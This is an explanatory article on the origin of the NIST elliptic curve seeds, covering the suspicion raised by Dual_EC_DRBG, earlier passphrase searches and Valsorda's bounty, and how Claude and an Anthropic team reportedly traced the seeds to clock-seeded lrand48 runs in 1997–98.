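# Claude's reconstruction of the NIST curve seeds as evidence of AI ability in cryptographic research

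## What are the NIST curve seeds, and why did their origin matter?

The NIST curves are fifteen elliptic curves that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2000 for digital signatures and for key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret over an open line. Ten of them came with a seed, a 160-bit number from which anyone can recompute one coefficient of the curve's equation. NIST got the seeds from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which did not explain how it had made them. For about 25 years cryptographers could not find out how the seeds were made, and some people suspected that the NSA had picked ones that led to curves it could break.

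In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds were the output of an ordinary random number routine that somebody had started from a computer's clock. An internal research version of the company's AI model, Claude, had found this in under half an hour. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result with a separate program and awarded the bounty, which had been open for three years.

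### Signatures and curves

A digital signature lets a reader check who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Signatures are secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Browsers check them whenever they open a secure website, and Valsorda notes that the certificates behind much of the web use NIST curves, especially P-256 and P-384.

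The signature scheme in question is ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. For the NIST curves that matter most here, the equation is

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a fixed, very large prime number and "mod p" means that only remainders after division by p count. A point on the curve is a pair of whole numbers (x, y), each smaller than p, that satisfies the equation. Take toy values, p = 11 and b = 7. Then (4, 2) is a point, because 64 − 12 + 7 is 59, which leaves 4 on division by 11, and 2² is also 4. In P-256 the prime has 256 bits and the curve has close to 2²⁵⁶ points.

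Adding two points on a curve gives a third point. The standard fixes one point, the base point G, for all users. A private key is a whole number k, and the matching public key is the point kG, meaning G added to itself k times. A computer calculates kG in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling. Finding k from kG is the discrete logarithm problem, and the best published general method takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points. For P-256 that is about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer could carry out.

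Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed this use of elliptic curves in papers published in 1986 and 1987. Most cryptographic applications now rely on it, according to *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (Bernstein and Lange, 2024).

### From seed to coefficient

The figure of 2¹²⁸ holds for a curve with no special structure, but some curves are much weaker. According to Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, researchers found a first weak class in 1990, and the public learned of another in 1997, the curves with exactly p points over a field of prime size p. Both kinds are easy to recognise and avoid. But the 1997 news came while a committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) was drafting X9.62, its standard for ECDSA, and members wondered how many more weak classes remained undiscovered.

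To address this, they included curves chosen at random, since a random curve is unlikely to fall into a rare special class. But nobody should use a curve without knowing how many points it has, and in 1997 counting the points on a random curve was still very difficult. Checking a count supplied by someone else is quick. An NSA representative on the committee offered to provide suitable curves.

The committee then needed some assurance that the NSA's curves really were random, and the seed was meant to give it. The procedure runs the seed through SHA-1, a hash function, which is a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can in practice steer the output or run it backward. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography*, NIST's current text on the curves, print the values for each curve. For P-256 the seed is

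C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90

which is 40 hexadecimal digits, or 20 bytes. SHA-1 yields 160 bits at a time, so a longer curve takes more than one run. The result for P-256 is a 256-bit number c that begins 7EFBA166. The coefficient b then has to satisfy

b²c ≡ −27 (mod p)

where −27 is the cube of the −3 in the curve's equation. For P-256 this gives a b that begins 5AC635D8.

Most seeds don't produce a usable curve. Sometimes no b satisfies the relation, and when one does, the designer has to count the curve's points and discard the curve unless the count is prime. Only about one 256-bit number in 177 is prime, so even an honest designer tries a few hundred seeds, on average, for each usable curve.

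The equation uses −3 and a special form of p because both make the arithmetic faster. The only explanation for the coefficient b is the seed, which looks random.

### What "verifiably random" guarantees

Curves made this way were called "verifiably random". Anyone can repeat the hashing and confirm that the published seed produces the published b. This rules out one way of cheating. A designer can't choose a b with a secret flaw and then find a seed for it, because that would require running SHA-1 backward.

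Under this label, a designer can still try seed after seed and keep one that happens to give a suitable curve, as the engineer Steve Weis explained in *'Jerry Solinas deserves a raise' with Steve Weis* (2023), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

Suppose that one usable curve in a million had a weakness that only the designer could recognise. The designer could hash one seed after another and test each usable curve until one had the weakness, which would take a million usable curves on average. The designer could then publish that seed and delete the others. The curve would pass every outside check, because the seed does hash to c, c does give b, and the number of points is prime. Even if the discarded seeds came to light, they would not be incriminating, because honest designers discard seeds too.

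Designers can avoid the suspicion by using a seed that leaves them hardly any choice. Slashdot's September 2013 post *Are the NIST Standard Elliptic Curves Back-doored?* gives a small counter and the digits of pi as examples, and criticizes the standard for using opaque numbers instead.

### From the NSA to a federal standard, and Dual_EC_DRBG

NSA mathematicians generated the curves around 1997. ANSI published them with their seeds in X9.62 in 1999, and NIST added them to its Digital Signature Standard, FIPS 186-2, in 2000. Anthropic says the seeds came "with no explanation or justification". In 2005 the NSA included P-256 and P-384 in Suite B, its list of recommended algorithms, which US agencies could use for classified communications.

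A scandal over a different NIST standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, turned the oddity into a public controversy. Dual_EC_DRBG was a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting value into a sequence of numbers that looks random. The same starting value always gives the same sequence. Cryptographic software takes secret keys from such generators, so anyone who can predict the output can learn the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG was built on an elliptic curve, and NIST's standard for it included two fixed points, P and Q, without explaining their source.

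That omission mattered because someone who first chose a secret number k and then set Q = kP could use k to predict the generator's output, while everyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find k. As Koblitz and Menezes recount, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, drew attention to this possibility at a conference in 2007. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a backdoor in the generator, meaning a deliberate weakness known only to whoever put it there. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA ten million dollars to make the generator the default in one of its products.

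After that, unexplained constants from the NSA in an elliptic curve standard looked sinister, including the curve seeds. The Slashdot post made the connection in the same month as the first newspaper report. A year later, *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014), a white paper addressed with some irony to "the black hat", analysed how hard it would be to break elliptic curve cryptography if an attacker had chosen the standard curve.

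People who suspected the NIST curves tended to blur a difference between them and Dual_EC_DRBG. Outsiders could write down exactly how the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor would work before they had any evidence that someone had used it, but nobody could name the weakness that the NSA was supposed to have searched for when the NIST curves were chosen.

### Was a malicious choice plausible?

Koblitz and Menezes thought the NSA had not chosen the seeds to produce secretly weak curves, mainly because the class of weak curves would have to be very large. There are about 2²⁵⁷ essentially different elliptic curves over a given 256-bit prime field, and about one in 2⁸ has a prime number of points and passes the known safety tests. Suppose that the NSA in 1997 could break a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ of these apparently safe curves, about one in a trillion. It would have had to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds, some 280 trillion, to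 find a weak curve. The weak class would contain about 2²⁰⁹ curves, a number with 63 digits. Koblitz and Menezes thought it highly unlikely that every researcher outside the agency could have missed so large a class from 1997 on, when nobody had found any new weak class over prime fields in that time.

The story is harder to believe if the weakness is common enough to make the search easy. If one curve in a million were weak, as in the example above, the search would shrink to a few hundred million seeds, but the rest of the world would have had to overlook a class of about 2²²⁹ weak curves.

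This argument from plausibility depends on the judgment that outsiders would have noticed, and it covers only the simplest kind of search. In 2017, Bernstein and Lange described to the two mathematicians a subtler search that needed a far smaller class of weak curves.

Koblitz and Menezes also argue from the agency's interests. Its defensive arm produced the curves in the 1990s, while most of what Snowden exposed dates from after 2001. Russian or Chinese mathematicians could also discover a flaw in the curves themselves, which the US government was going to use to protect its own secrets. The Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor carried no such risk, since it was useless to anyone without k. The argument about risk seems strong, but the one about the defensive arm's good character will mostly persuade people who already trust it.

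Valsorda writes that most practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves even before the origin of the seeds came out, and Anthropic told readers that "Most researchers trusted the curves already." But even mistaken doubts can discourage people from using a curve. Koblitz and Menezes, who had argued that the curves were sound, still advised choosing others, partly because there had been so much talk that one might as well avoid them. The mathematician John Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says that the suspicion held back adoption. Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic curves after 2013, which is compatible with Cook's remark because a wary engineer could switch from NIST's curves to other elliptic curves. The usual alternative was Curve25519, which Bernstein designed without an NSA seed.

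The strength of elliptic curves of this size is a separate question from the origin of the seeds, and it was open again by the end of 2026. In early December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves, including Curve25519 as well as P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the choices that Valsorda takes as a hint were already in the agency's earlier guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies have said their unreleased models found the weaknesses behind the warning. If Valsorda is right, a rigged seed would not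 explain the weakness, because it also affects Curve25519, which the NSA did not help choose.

### What an explanation had to look like

Dispelling the suspicion about the seeds required a recipe that reproduces the published numbers bit for bit and leaves the designer too few choices to search through. The only account on record came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician associated with the curves, who recalled hashing a joking English sentence but could no longer remember the sentence.

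A more ordinary way for a programmer in 1997 to get 20 arbitrary bytes was to call a pseudorandom generator, which needs a starting value. (Programmers often call that a seed too, but here "seed" always means the published number behind a curve.) Programmers commonly take the starting value from the computer's clock as a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The timestamp 871696354 stands for 01:52:34 Universal Time on 16 August 1997. A year has only about 31.5 million seconds, so if someone started a known generator this way in a roughly known year, a computer can try every possible starting value.

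## What had people tried before October 2026?

Most of the recorded effort went into recovering the joking sentence that Jerry Solinas remembered hashing. Solinas himself was the first to try.

### Solinas's emails

Solinas told the story in emails to Daniel Bernstein, the designer of Curve25519. In July 2014 he wrote that he had enjoyed Bernstein's new paper and could now cross "become an evil Internet meme" off his bucket list. Bernstein answered on 6 September and asked, out of curiosity, where the seeds for P-256 and the other curves had come from.

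Ten days later Solinas replied that he and his colleagues had generated all the seeds by hashing a humorous message, using SHA-1 as far as he could recall. They no longer knew the exact message or how they had hashed it. He said this was too bad, "since we could prove our innocence by disclosing the details".

If Solinas was right, the NSA hashed a message to get the seed, then hashed the seed as the standard describes. An outsider would have to guess the message, which people later called the "pre-seed", exactly, because a sentence that is wrong by one comma gives a completely different hash.

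Bernstein wrote again in June 2015. Somebody called Kevin had told him the message was something like "Jerry will get a raise", and he wanted examples of similar messages. He also asked how the NSA had made further seeds from the same message, since most seeds fail to give a usable curve. The programmer could have added a counter to the message and hashed it again with each new number, or hashed the previous hash. Bernstein offered to "throw some cluster time at this".

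Solinas thought that there had been a counter. He gave "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and "Bob and Jerry rule" as examples of the kind of message it had been. Bob Reiter, who had written the code, didn't remember the details either. They had also failed to find archives from the time, which Solinas joked were on a hard drive somewhere near the Ark of the Covenant. "We really didn't think it would ever matter," he wrote. The printed exchange ends there, with no mention of whether Bernstein ran a search.

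Bernstein and Lange published the emails as Appendix C of an August 2024 version of their paper on safe curves. Solinas had died in early 2023. People who took up the search that year probably didn't have his wording, because the hints then circulating included a possible second person in the sentence but not the name Bob.

### Steve Weis's investigation

Around 2018, Steve Weis started by requesting records from NIST and the NSA under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask US agencies for documents. NIST answered that it had no documentation on the seeds in its own standard. The NSA replied once and then stopped responding.

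Weis talked about these requests on Security Cryptography Whatever in October 2023. He thought he had worded them badly, as questions the agencies couldn't really answer, and that someone more practised at making requests might get further. Somebody had also told him that some of the NSA's papers might become public automatically after 25 years, which had just passed. NIST's empty answer made more sense to him once he saw that NIST had copied some of its curves from the ANSI standard. The copying accounts for P-192 and P-256, but the seeds of P-224, P-384 and P-521 first appeared in NIST's own document.

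In 2023 another online argument about the NSA prompted Weis to try again, this time by writing to people who might know. Alfred Menezes, who according to Weis had chaired the ANSI committee, confirmed in writing that Solinas had handed over the seeds. Weis noted that this didn't prove Solinas had generated them.

Weis said four people had told him about the forgotten phrase. Two were former NSA employees, and another had worked on internet standards at the time. These three didn't want him to name them, one of them to avoid embarrassing Solinas. Bernstein and Lange had also mentioned the story in comments to NIST.

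The fullest version came from an acquaintance of Solinas, in a passage from Weis's article that Valsorda quotes in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. Solinas had told them the seed was something like the SHA-1 hash of "Jerry deserves a raise." He lost the exact phrase when his computer was replaced or upgraded. When the controversy began, he tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched.

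Weis also looked for support in the documents. The seeds are 160 bits long, the length of a SHA-1 output, and the ANSI standard names SHA-1. In technical memos for the internet standards body, Solinas had described picking an arbitrary string, hashing it and starting over if the curve was unsuitable. That description fits the published step from seed to curve just as well as a hidden step before it, which weakens the support. Weis admitted on the podcast that the source "could be anything", even Solinas rolling dice on his table.

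As a joke, several other seeds in the ANSI document spell out the name of Minghua Qu, a cryptographer at the company Certicom, in ordinary character codes. These seeds evidently didn't come from the NSA, and the name's position varies among them. Weis thought they counted a little against a conspiracy, since the plotters' rigged seeds would have had to appear in the same document as seeds signed with someone's name. Thomas Ptacek, one of the podcast's hosts, answered that a designer could shift or abbreviate a name in so many ways that they could still search the variants for a seed that suited them.

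By the end, Weis was confident that the seeds had come from the NSA through Solinas. Several people had told him the story about the phrase, but he could not verify it. He hoped that someone who had been on the committee or at the NSA would at least confirm it under their own name, so that others could decide whether to believe them.

### Valsorda's bounty

Weis's article led Filippo Valsorda to offer a bounty in October 2023 for the pre-seeds of five curves.

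| Curve | Published seed |
|---|---|
| P-192 | 3045AE6FC8422F64ED579528D38120EAE12196D5 |
| P-224 | BD71344799D5C7FCDC45B59FA3B9AB8F6A948BC5 |
| P-256 | C49D360886E704936A6678E1139D26B7819F7E90 |
| P-384 | A335926AA319A27A1D00896A6773A4827ACDAC73 |
| P-521 | D09E8800291CB85396CC6717393284AAA0DA64BA |

The prize began at $8,192 and rose to $12,288. Eleven other people contributed, and Valsorda personally guaranteed the full amount. Half was for the first person to send in at least one pre-seed and half for the first to send in all five. The prize would triple to $36,864 if the winner gave it to a US charity. The offer would lapse if the answer became public some other way.

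Valsorda was open to any method of finding the answer, including brute force, clever guessing, tracking down NSA employees or digging out an old backup from a former job at NIST. But he addressed the challenge mainly to password crackers, who already had software for hashing huge numbers of guesses and comparing the results with a target.

Valsorda's advice to them started from the phrase story. The input was probably an English sentence that mentioned Solinas and perhaps someone else, probably with a counter. Nobody knew whether the sentence ended with a full stop or a line break, or whether the counter came before or after the punctuation. The counter might be in binary or in decimal digits, with or without leading zeros. The NSA might have used one sentence for all the curves or a new one for each, and P-192 and P-256, which appeared before the others, might follow a different pattern.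 He warned that the secondhand recollections could also be wrong in some details.

He estimated with 99% confidence that the counter was below 1,175 for P-256 and below 2,400 for the largest curve. These limits are too low because they leave out the many hashes that give no coefficient b. Even so, a computer can try several thousand counter values for a sentence almost instantly.

Valsorda also recommended checking each guess against ten more seeds that carried no prize, five from the ANSI standard and five from NIST's curves over binary fields, a different kind of number system. Computing the hash is the slow part, and comparing it with fifteen values instead of five adds almost no time. A match with any of them would have revealed the pattern.

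He later suggested that the programmer might have hashed the sentence only once and then added 1 to the result until a usable curve appeared. The published seed would then be slightly larger than the hash, so even the correct sentence would not give an exact match. Valsorda therefore counted down from each of the ten seeds for ordinary prime-field curves and published about 12,000 values to compare against. Searchers could get the same effect by comparing only the first 16 of the 20 bytes, since adding a small number almost never changes those.

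In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) told his readers about the bounty and called it "a fun challenge". He quoted a version of the story in which the phrase was "Give Jerry a raise" and finding it would be a devastating blow to the theory that the curves were malicious.

One of Valsorda's readers found it hard to believe that the NSA's expert had kept no notes, or that the agency couldn't recover the phrase with all its computers. Another objected that Solinas could have hashed many sentences and kept the one whose curve suited the agency. Valsorda had acknowledged in his announcement that an English sentence would not be a complete guarantee, but he still thought it worth having because he considered the fears unfounded and wanted to clear them up.

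### The searches themselves

Schneier's readers also disagreed about the cost of a search. One estimated that a five-word phrase has around 2⁵⁰ possibilities and thought a search shouldn't take long or cost much. Another expected it to cost more than the prize.

A single modern graphics card can compute ten billion SHA-1 hashes a second, so 2⁵⁰ hashes take about 31 hours. Trying a thousand counter values for every phrase raises that to about three and a half years on one card, or two weeks on a hundred cards. Each further variation in punctuation or the form of the counter multiplies the work again. The search can succeed only if the real sentence is on the list of phrases.

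At least one group, from the community around the Ethereum blockchain network, tried to organise a larger effort. Ethereum developers had proposed built-in support for P-256. The organisers asked for donations in *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, and set out to find the input behind the P-256 seed using the hint in Valsorda's announcement.

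Anthropic employees were among those who had earlier followed the passphrase rumour and found nothing, according to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), an explainer based on the company's own post.

Nobody appears to have published a list of the phrases they tried, their code or the amount of computing they used. Solinas's attempts from memory, the Ethereum drive and the work by Anthropic's staff are each recorded in only a sentence or two. We therefore can't tell how many phrases people had ruled out by 2026, or whether anyone had run a search as large as the one in the calculation above.

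There also seems to be no record of anyone testing ordinary random number generators before 2026. Weis had remarked that the source could be anything, which would include a generator, but the alternatives Valsorda listed were all different ways to write or hash a sentence. Somebody may have tried generators privately, since people seldom write up a search that finds nothing.

On 15 October 2026, ten people from Anthropic claimed the whole bounty. Their answer was a random number generator rather than a sentence. Valsorda lists Weis among them, along with Amir Omidi, who had helped fund the prize in 2023. The team gave its winnings to the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, a free service for website certificates. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Shannon Robinson (2026) thanked the team on the group's behalf for the donation, which had been tripled to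 $36,864.

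## What did Claude do in half an hour?

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked Claude in October 2026 where the seeds had come from, without mentioning the passphrase story. The employee used an internal research version of the model that Anthropic has not released to the public.

The story was probably in Claude's training data anyway, because Weis's article and Valsorda's bounty announcement had been on the web for three years. But the request didn't mention sentences or hashes, which Valsorda had advised the password crackers to try. If the employee was one of the ten people who later claimed the bounty, the omission was probably deliberate, because that group included Weis.

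### What the half-hour covers

*Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude took less than half an hour to trace the five seeds in the bounty (those of P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521) to their source.

Anthropic also explained five more seeds from the ANSI standard, the seeds of four curves over binary fields, and the base points of six curves. Antipov mentions the ANSI seeds and the base points but gives no time for them, so some or all of these results may have come after the half hour.

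The employee asked in October, and the team claimed the bounty at most two weeks later, on 15 October at 01:07:51 Universal Time. Anthropic published its post the next day.

### From a guess about software to a pattern in the seeds

Claude started from the software that a programmer of the time would have had, whereas earlier searchers had started from what Solinas remembered. According to Owen, whose explainer summarises Anthropic's post, Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the pseudorandom generators in the C library, the standard set of functions that comes with the language.

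These generators are good enough for simulations but weak for cryptography, because their output has patterns that an outsider can detect. Those patterns also made the guess testable. Claude wrote a scanner, a program that checked whether pieces of each published seed looked like consecutive outputs of such a generator. According to InternetUA's *Claude розкрив таємницю АНБ за 30 хвилин* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of other outlets' reports, Claude tried 34 combinations of generators and pieces of data.

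Claude then noticed something odd about some of the seeds. A 20-byte seed divides into five words of 32 bits each, and in these seeds the top bit of every word, its leftmost binary digit, was zero. InternetUA places the pattern in the seeds of the binary-field curves. The seed that NIST prints for one of them, B-233, is

74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3

A word written in hexadecimal has a zero top bit if its first digit is 7 or lower, and here the first digits are 7, 7, 0, 4 and 0. The P-256 seed lacks this pattern because three of its five words begin with 8 or C. So the clue was in seeds that carried no prize, which Valsorda had mentioned only as extra values for searchers to check their guesses against.

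Owen repeats Anthropic's figure of 1 in 5,810 for the probability of this happening by chance, without explaining what the figure counts. It fits the ten seeds that NIST published for its own curves, five over prime fields and five over binary fields. A random bit is zero half the time, so all five top bits of a random seed are zero with probability 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32. The probability that at least four seeds out of ten have the pattern is then

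Σ (k = 4 to 10) C(10, k) · (1/32)ᵏ · (31/32)¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1/5,810

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k seeds out of ten. Four is also the number of binary-curve seeds that Anthropic went on to explain. The fifth, for the curve B-163, begins with an 8 and so lacks the pattern, and Antipov lists it among the things that nobody has yet reconstructed.

The probability of 1 in 5,810 was a good lead but not proof, because anyone who runs enough tests on random data will eventually find an unlikely result. If each of the 34 combinations had the same 1 in 5,810 chance of producing such a coincidence, the chance of at least one would have been about 1 in 170. Claude still had to show that a particular generator could produce the seeds.

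### Recovering the generator's state

The zeros fitted a function called lrand48. Behind it is a generator with an internal state, a 48-bit number that changes at every call by the rule

new state = 25,214,903,917 × old state + 11 (mod 2⁴⁸)

lrand48 is a linear congruential generator. After each update, it returns only the top 31 bits of its new state. Storing a 31-bit number in a 32-bit word leaves the top bit zero, and five such words make a 20-byte seed like the one for B-233. If the NSA had hashed a sentence to make these seeds, the top bit of each word would have been as random as the rest.

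The prime-field seeds, which carried the prize, were harder. The program had built them one byte at a time, so each call contributed only eight bits, and the bytes show no regular zeros. Someone who sees 31 bits of a state has 17 left to find, which leaves 131,072 possibilities. If only eight bits are known, 40 are missing and there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities.

For these seeds Claude used LLL, a 1982 algorithm named after its inventors, Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász. It works here because a known formula produces each state from the previous one, so the missing bits of one call depend on those of the others. The possible solutions form a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the true solution lies unusually close to a position determined by the known bits. LLL is good at finding such points, and Owen describes it as a standard tool for generators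 that reveal only part of their state.

Once Claude had one complete state, it could work out all the earlier ones, because this kind of generator runs backward as easily as forward. A toy version might use the rule "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16". Starting from state 7, the rule gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the next state is 6. Subtracting 3 from 6 and multiplying by 13 gives 39, which leaves a remainder of 7, the earlier state. Multiplying by 13 undoes multiplying by 5 because 5 × 13 is 65, which leaves a remainder of 1.

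Claude stepped each recovered state back until it reached one that srand48, the function that initializes the generator, could have produced. srand48 copies the programmer's starting value into the upper 32 bits of the state and fills the lower 16 with a fixed pattern. One state in 65,536 has this pattern by chance, so the upper 32 bits also had to make sense as a starting value. For all five prizewinning seeds, those bits held a Unix timestamp between May 1997 and April 1998.

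### Why some accounts name drand48

Antipov, Owen and InternetUA say the seeds came from lrand48, while Valsorda says drand48. The two functions share the same state and updating rule, and differ only in what they return. lrand48 returns a whole number, while drand48 divides the state by 2⁴⁸ and returns a fraction between 0 and 1.

A programmer can get a byte from drand48 by multiplying the fraction it returns by 256 and dropping everything after the decimal point, which leaves the top eight bits of the state. The top eight bits of lrand48's output are the same, so we can't tell from the prime-field seeds which function the NSA's program called. The binary-curve seeds suggest it was lrand48, because their words are 31 bits long.

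### The run behind P-256

On 16 August 1997, at 01:52:34 Universal Time, somebody started a program that took the number 871696354 from the computer's clock. If the clock was right and the computer was at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, the local time was 9:52 p.m. on Friday, 15 August.

The program passed the number to srand48 and drew 20 bytes from the generator as the first candidate seed. It then ran the candidate through the ANSI procedure and, if that gave no usable curve, drew the next 20 bytes and tried again.

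The seed published in the standard was candidate 1,842. It exactly matches bytes 36,821 to 36,840 of the generator's output. Candidate 876 would also have given a usable curve, and nobody has explained why the program skipped it.

Long before this, a participant in *Safe ECC usage*, a discussion on an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) mailing list, had found independent evidence of the seed's age. The participant searched the web for the P-256 seed, hoping to find its earliest appearance, and found both it and the P-192 seed in a draft of the ANSI standard. The draft's file name carries the date 17 November 1997, three months after the clock reading.

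### The other curves and the base points

The same procedure accounts for the other four NIST curves in the bounty and for five curves that appear only in the ANSI standard. Valsorda reran it with his own program and listed the clock readings and candidate numbers.

| Clock reading (Universal Time) | Published curves, with candidate numbers |
|---|---|
| 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | prime239v1 (2,185), prime239v2 (2,320), prime239v3 (3,048) |
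| 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | P-192 (139), prime192v3 (5,228), prime192v2 (6,013) |
| 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | P-521 (1,136) |
| 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | P-256 (1,842) |
| 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | P-384 (2,688) |
| 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | P-224 (7,026) |

The names that begin with "prime" are ANSI's. The ten seeds come from only six clock readings because the program sometimes kept searching after it found a usable curve. The two runs in May 1997 produced P-192 and all five ANSI curves. Whoever ran the program returned to it over almost eleven months. P-224 needed by far the longest search, with more than seven thousand candidates.

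The starting values of the four binary-curve seeds, read as timestamps, fall in February 1984, before anyone had published the idea of elliptic curve cryptography. Doubling them gives 17 April 1998, two weeks after the run for P-224. Unix time starts in 1970 and April 1998 is a little over 28 years later, so half of an April 1998 timestamp falls in early 1984.

Owen reports Anthropic's suggestion that the program may have halved the clock reading before using it. This is a guess, but it affects only the calendar date. The generator produces the four seeds from the halved values even if no one knows why the programmer halved them.

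A seed fixes a curve's coefficient b but not its base point G, so the base points needed a separate explanation. According to Owen, Anthropic traced the base points of six curves from May 1997, including P-192, to the random number generator in FreeLIP, a package for calculating with very large whole numbers. Arjen Lenstra, one of the three inventors of LLL, wrote FreeLIP. The number of published curves from the two May runs is also six. Anthropic says that nobody had explained a NIST base point before, and those of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 are still unexplained.

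### Who did what

Owen's summary credits Claude with every technical step from the guess about the C library to the clock readings. Valsorda writes in his post that ten members of Anthropic's staff "solved the riddle", and he doesn't mention Claude. The ten are Weis, Omidi, Nicholas Carlini, Paul Crowley, Henry de Valence, Ava Howell, Iain McGinniss, Lucy Sweet, Zack Voase and John Wood. Robinson, writing for the charity that received the prize, also names them as the solvers and says they "enlisted Claude's help".

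These accounts can be reconciled. Somebody had to claim the bounty and choose a charity, and the ten did both. Anthropic published the result under the heading of its Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do in areas such as computer security, and credited Claude in the title. People at the company also chose the question and decided what to put in the request.

Claude's share of the further finds is harder to determine. Antipov attributes the base points to Claude, while Valsorda says that "the Anthropic team" worked out the binary-curve seeds. Either attribution could be shorthand for people and Claude working together.

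Weis had been looking into the seeds since around 2018 and knew as much about the earlier attempts as anyone. With him on the team, Anthropic was well placed to judge whether an answer was new. He could also have helped steer the model, though these accounts contain no evidence that he did.

The evidence that Claude carried out the technical steps itself comes from Anthropic, which benefits when its model looks capable. Anthropic's post includes the timestamps, the candidate numbers and a short program that regenerates the seeds, so anyone can test the answer. There appears to be no public transcript of the session, which would show the full wording of the request, any dead ends and any help Claude got. There also doesn't seem to be a public record of what the session cost or how many times Anthropic's staff had put the question to Claude before it succeeded.

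## How do we know the answer is right, and what is still unexplained?

Anyone with a computer can check the answer without trusting Anthropic, because a clock reading and a candidate number are enough to regenerate all 160 bits of a seed. For P-256, those numbers are 871696354 and 1,842.

### Regenerating a seed

The checker passes the clock reading to srand48, which sets the generator's 48-bit state to

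33F507E2 330E

in hexadecimal: the clock reading, then the fixed pattern. The checker then updates the state over and over and writes down its top eight bits each time. After 1,841 candidates of 20 bytes each, the next 20 bytes are C4, 9D, 36, 08 and so on, ending in 90, which is the published seed of P-256. If the checker starts from a clock reading one second later, the bytes at that position don't match.

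Valsorda checked the answer with his own program, written in Go, instead of relying on Anthropic's. It produced all ten prime-field seeds and ran every candidate through the ANSI procedure to see which ones gave usable curves. He had guaranteed the prize money himself, so he had a financial reason to be careful. He then awarded the full bounty, although his announcement had offered it for "cracking these five hashes" and the seeds turned out not to be hashes.

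### Could the match be a coincidence?

Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. The longest run reached candidate 7,026, so 2¹³ candidates for each starting second is a fair allowance. That makes about 2³⁹ blocks of 20 bytes that the program could have produced in 1997 and 1998, against 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The probability that any of those blocks would match the P-256 seed by accident is at most

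2³⁹ / 2¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹²¹

or about one in 2.7 × 10³⁶. Claude tried several generators before it found the right one, which gives coincidence more chances, but even a million different programs would only raise the probability to about 2⁻¹⁰¹. And the other nine seeds match too. Together the ten seeds contain 1,600 bits, while six clock readings and ten candidate numbers take only about 286 bits to write down.

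Almost no 160-bit number has a matching clock reading, so the NSA can't have picked a rigged seed first and then looked for a reading to match it.

The match doesn't prove that the starting values came from a clock, because srand48 accepts any 32-bit number and somebody could have typed 871696354 by hand. But only about one 32-bit number in 68 is a timestamp from 1997 or 1998, so the chance that six random starting values would all fall in those two years is about one in 100 billion. Either the program read a clock or somebody deliberately chose values that look like timestamps.

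The times of day are weak evidence that the starting values came from a real clock. In Maryland time, all six readings fall between 7:52 a.m. and 9:52 p.m. If somebody had searched every second of the two years for starting values that suited them, all six would have fallen outside the hours from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. only about one time in eleven. However, a careful cheat could have searched only the daytime.

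### The curves that the program passed over

Valsorda's program also found 11 candidates that would have given usable curves but that nobody published.

| Run started (Universal Time) | Published curves | Usable candidates skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997 | prime239v1, v2, v3 | 36; 1,562; 2,491; 2,682; 2,863 |
| 18 May 1997 | P-192, prime192v2, v3 | 2,198; 5,405 |
| 8 August 1997 | P-521 | none |
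| 16 August 1997 | P-256 | 876 |
| 30 August 1997 | P-384 | none |
| 3 April 1998 | P-224 | 777; 1,485; 5,736 |

This list already allows for one rule that Valsorda had to infer from the results because it isn't in the ANSI standard. The program rejected a curve if its number of points, n, took more bits to write down than the prime p. The two numbers are always close, but n can be slightly larger. For P-521 the prime is 2⁵²¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in 521 bits, so the rule excludes every curve with more than p points, which is about half of them. Valsorda could exclude the simpler rule that n must be smaller than p, because the published curve prime239v2 has more than p points and its n still fits in 239 bits.

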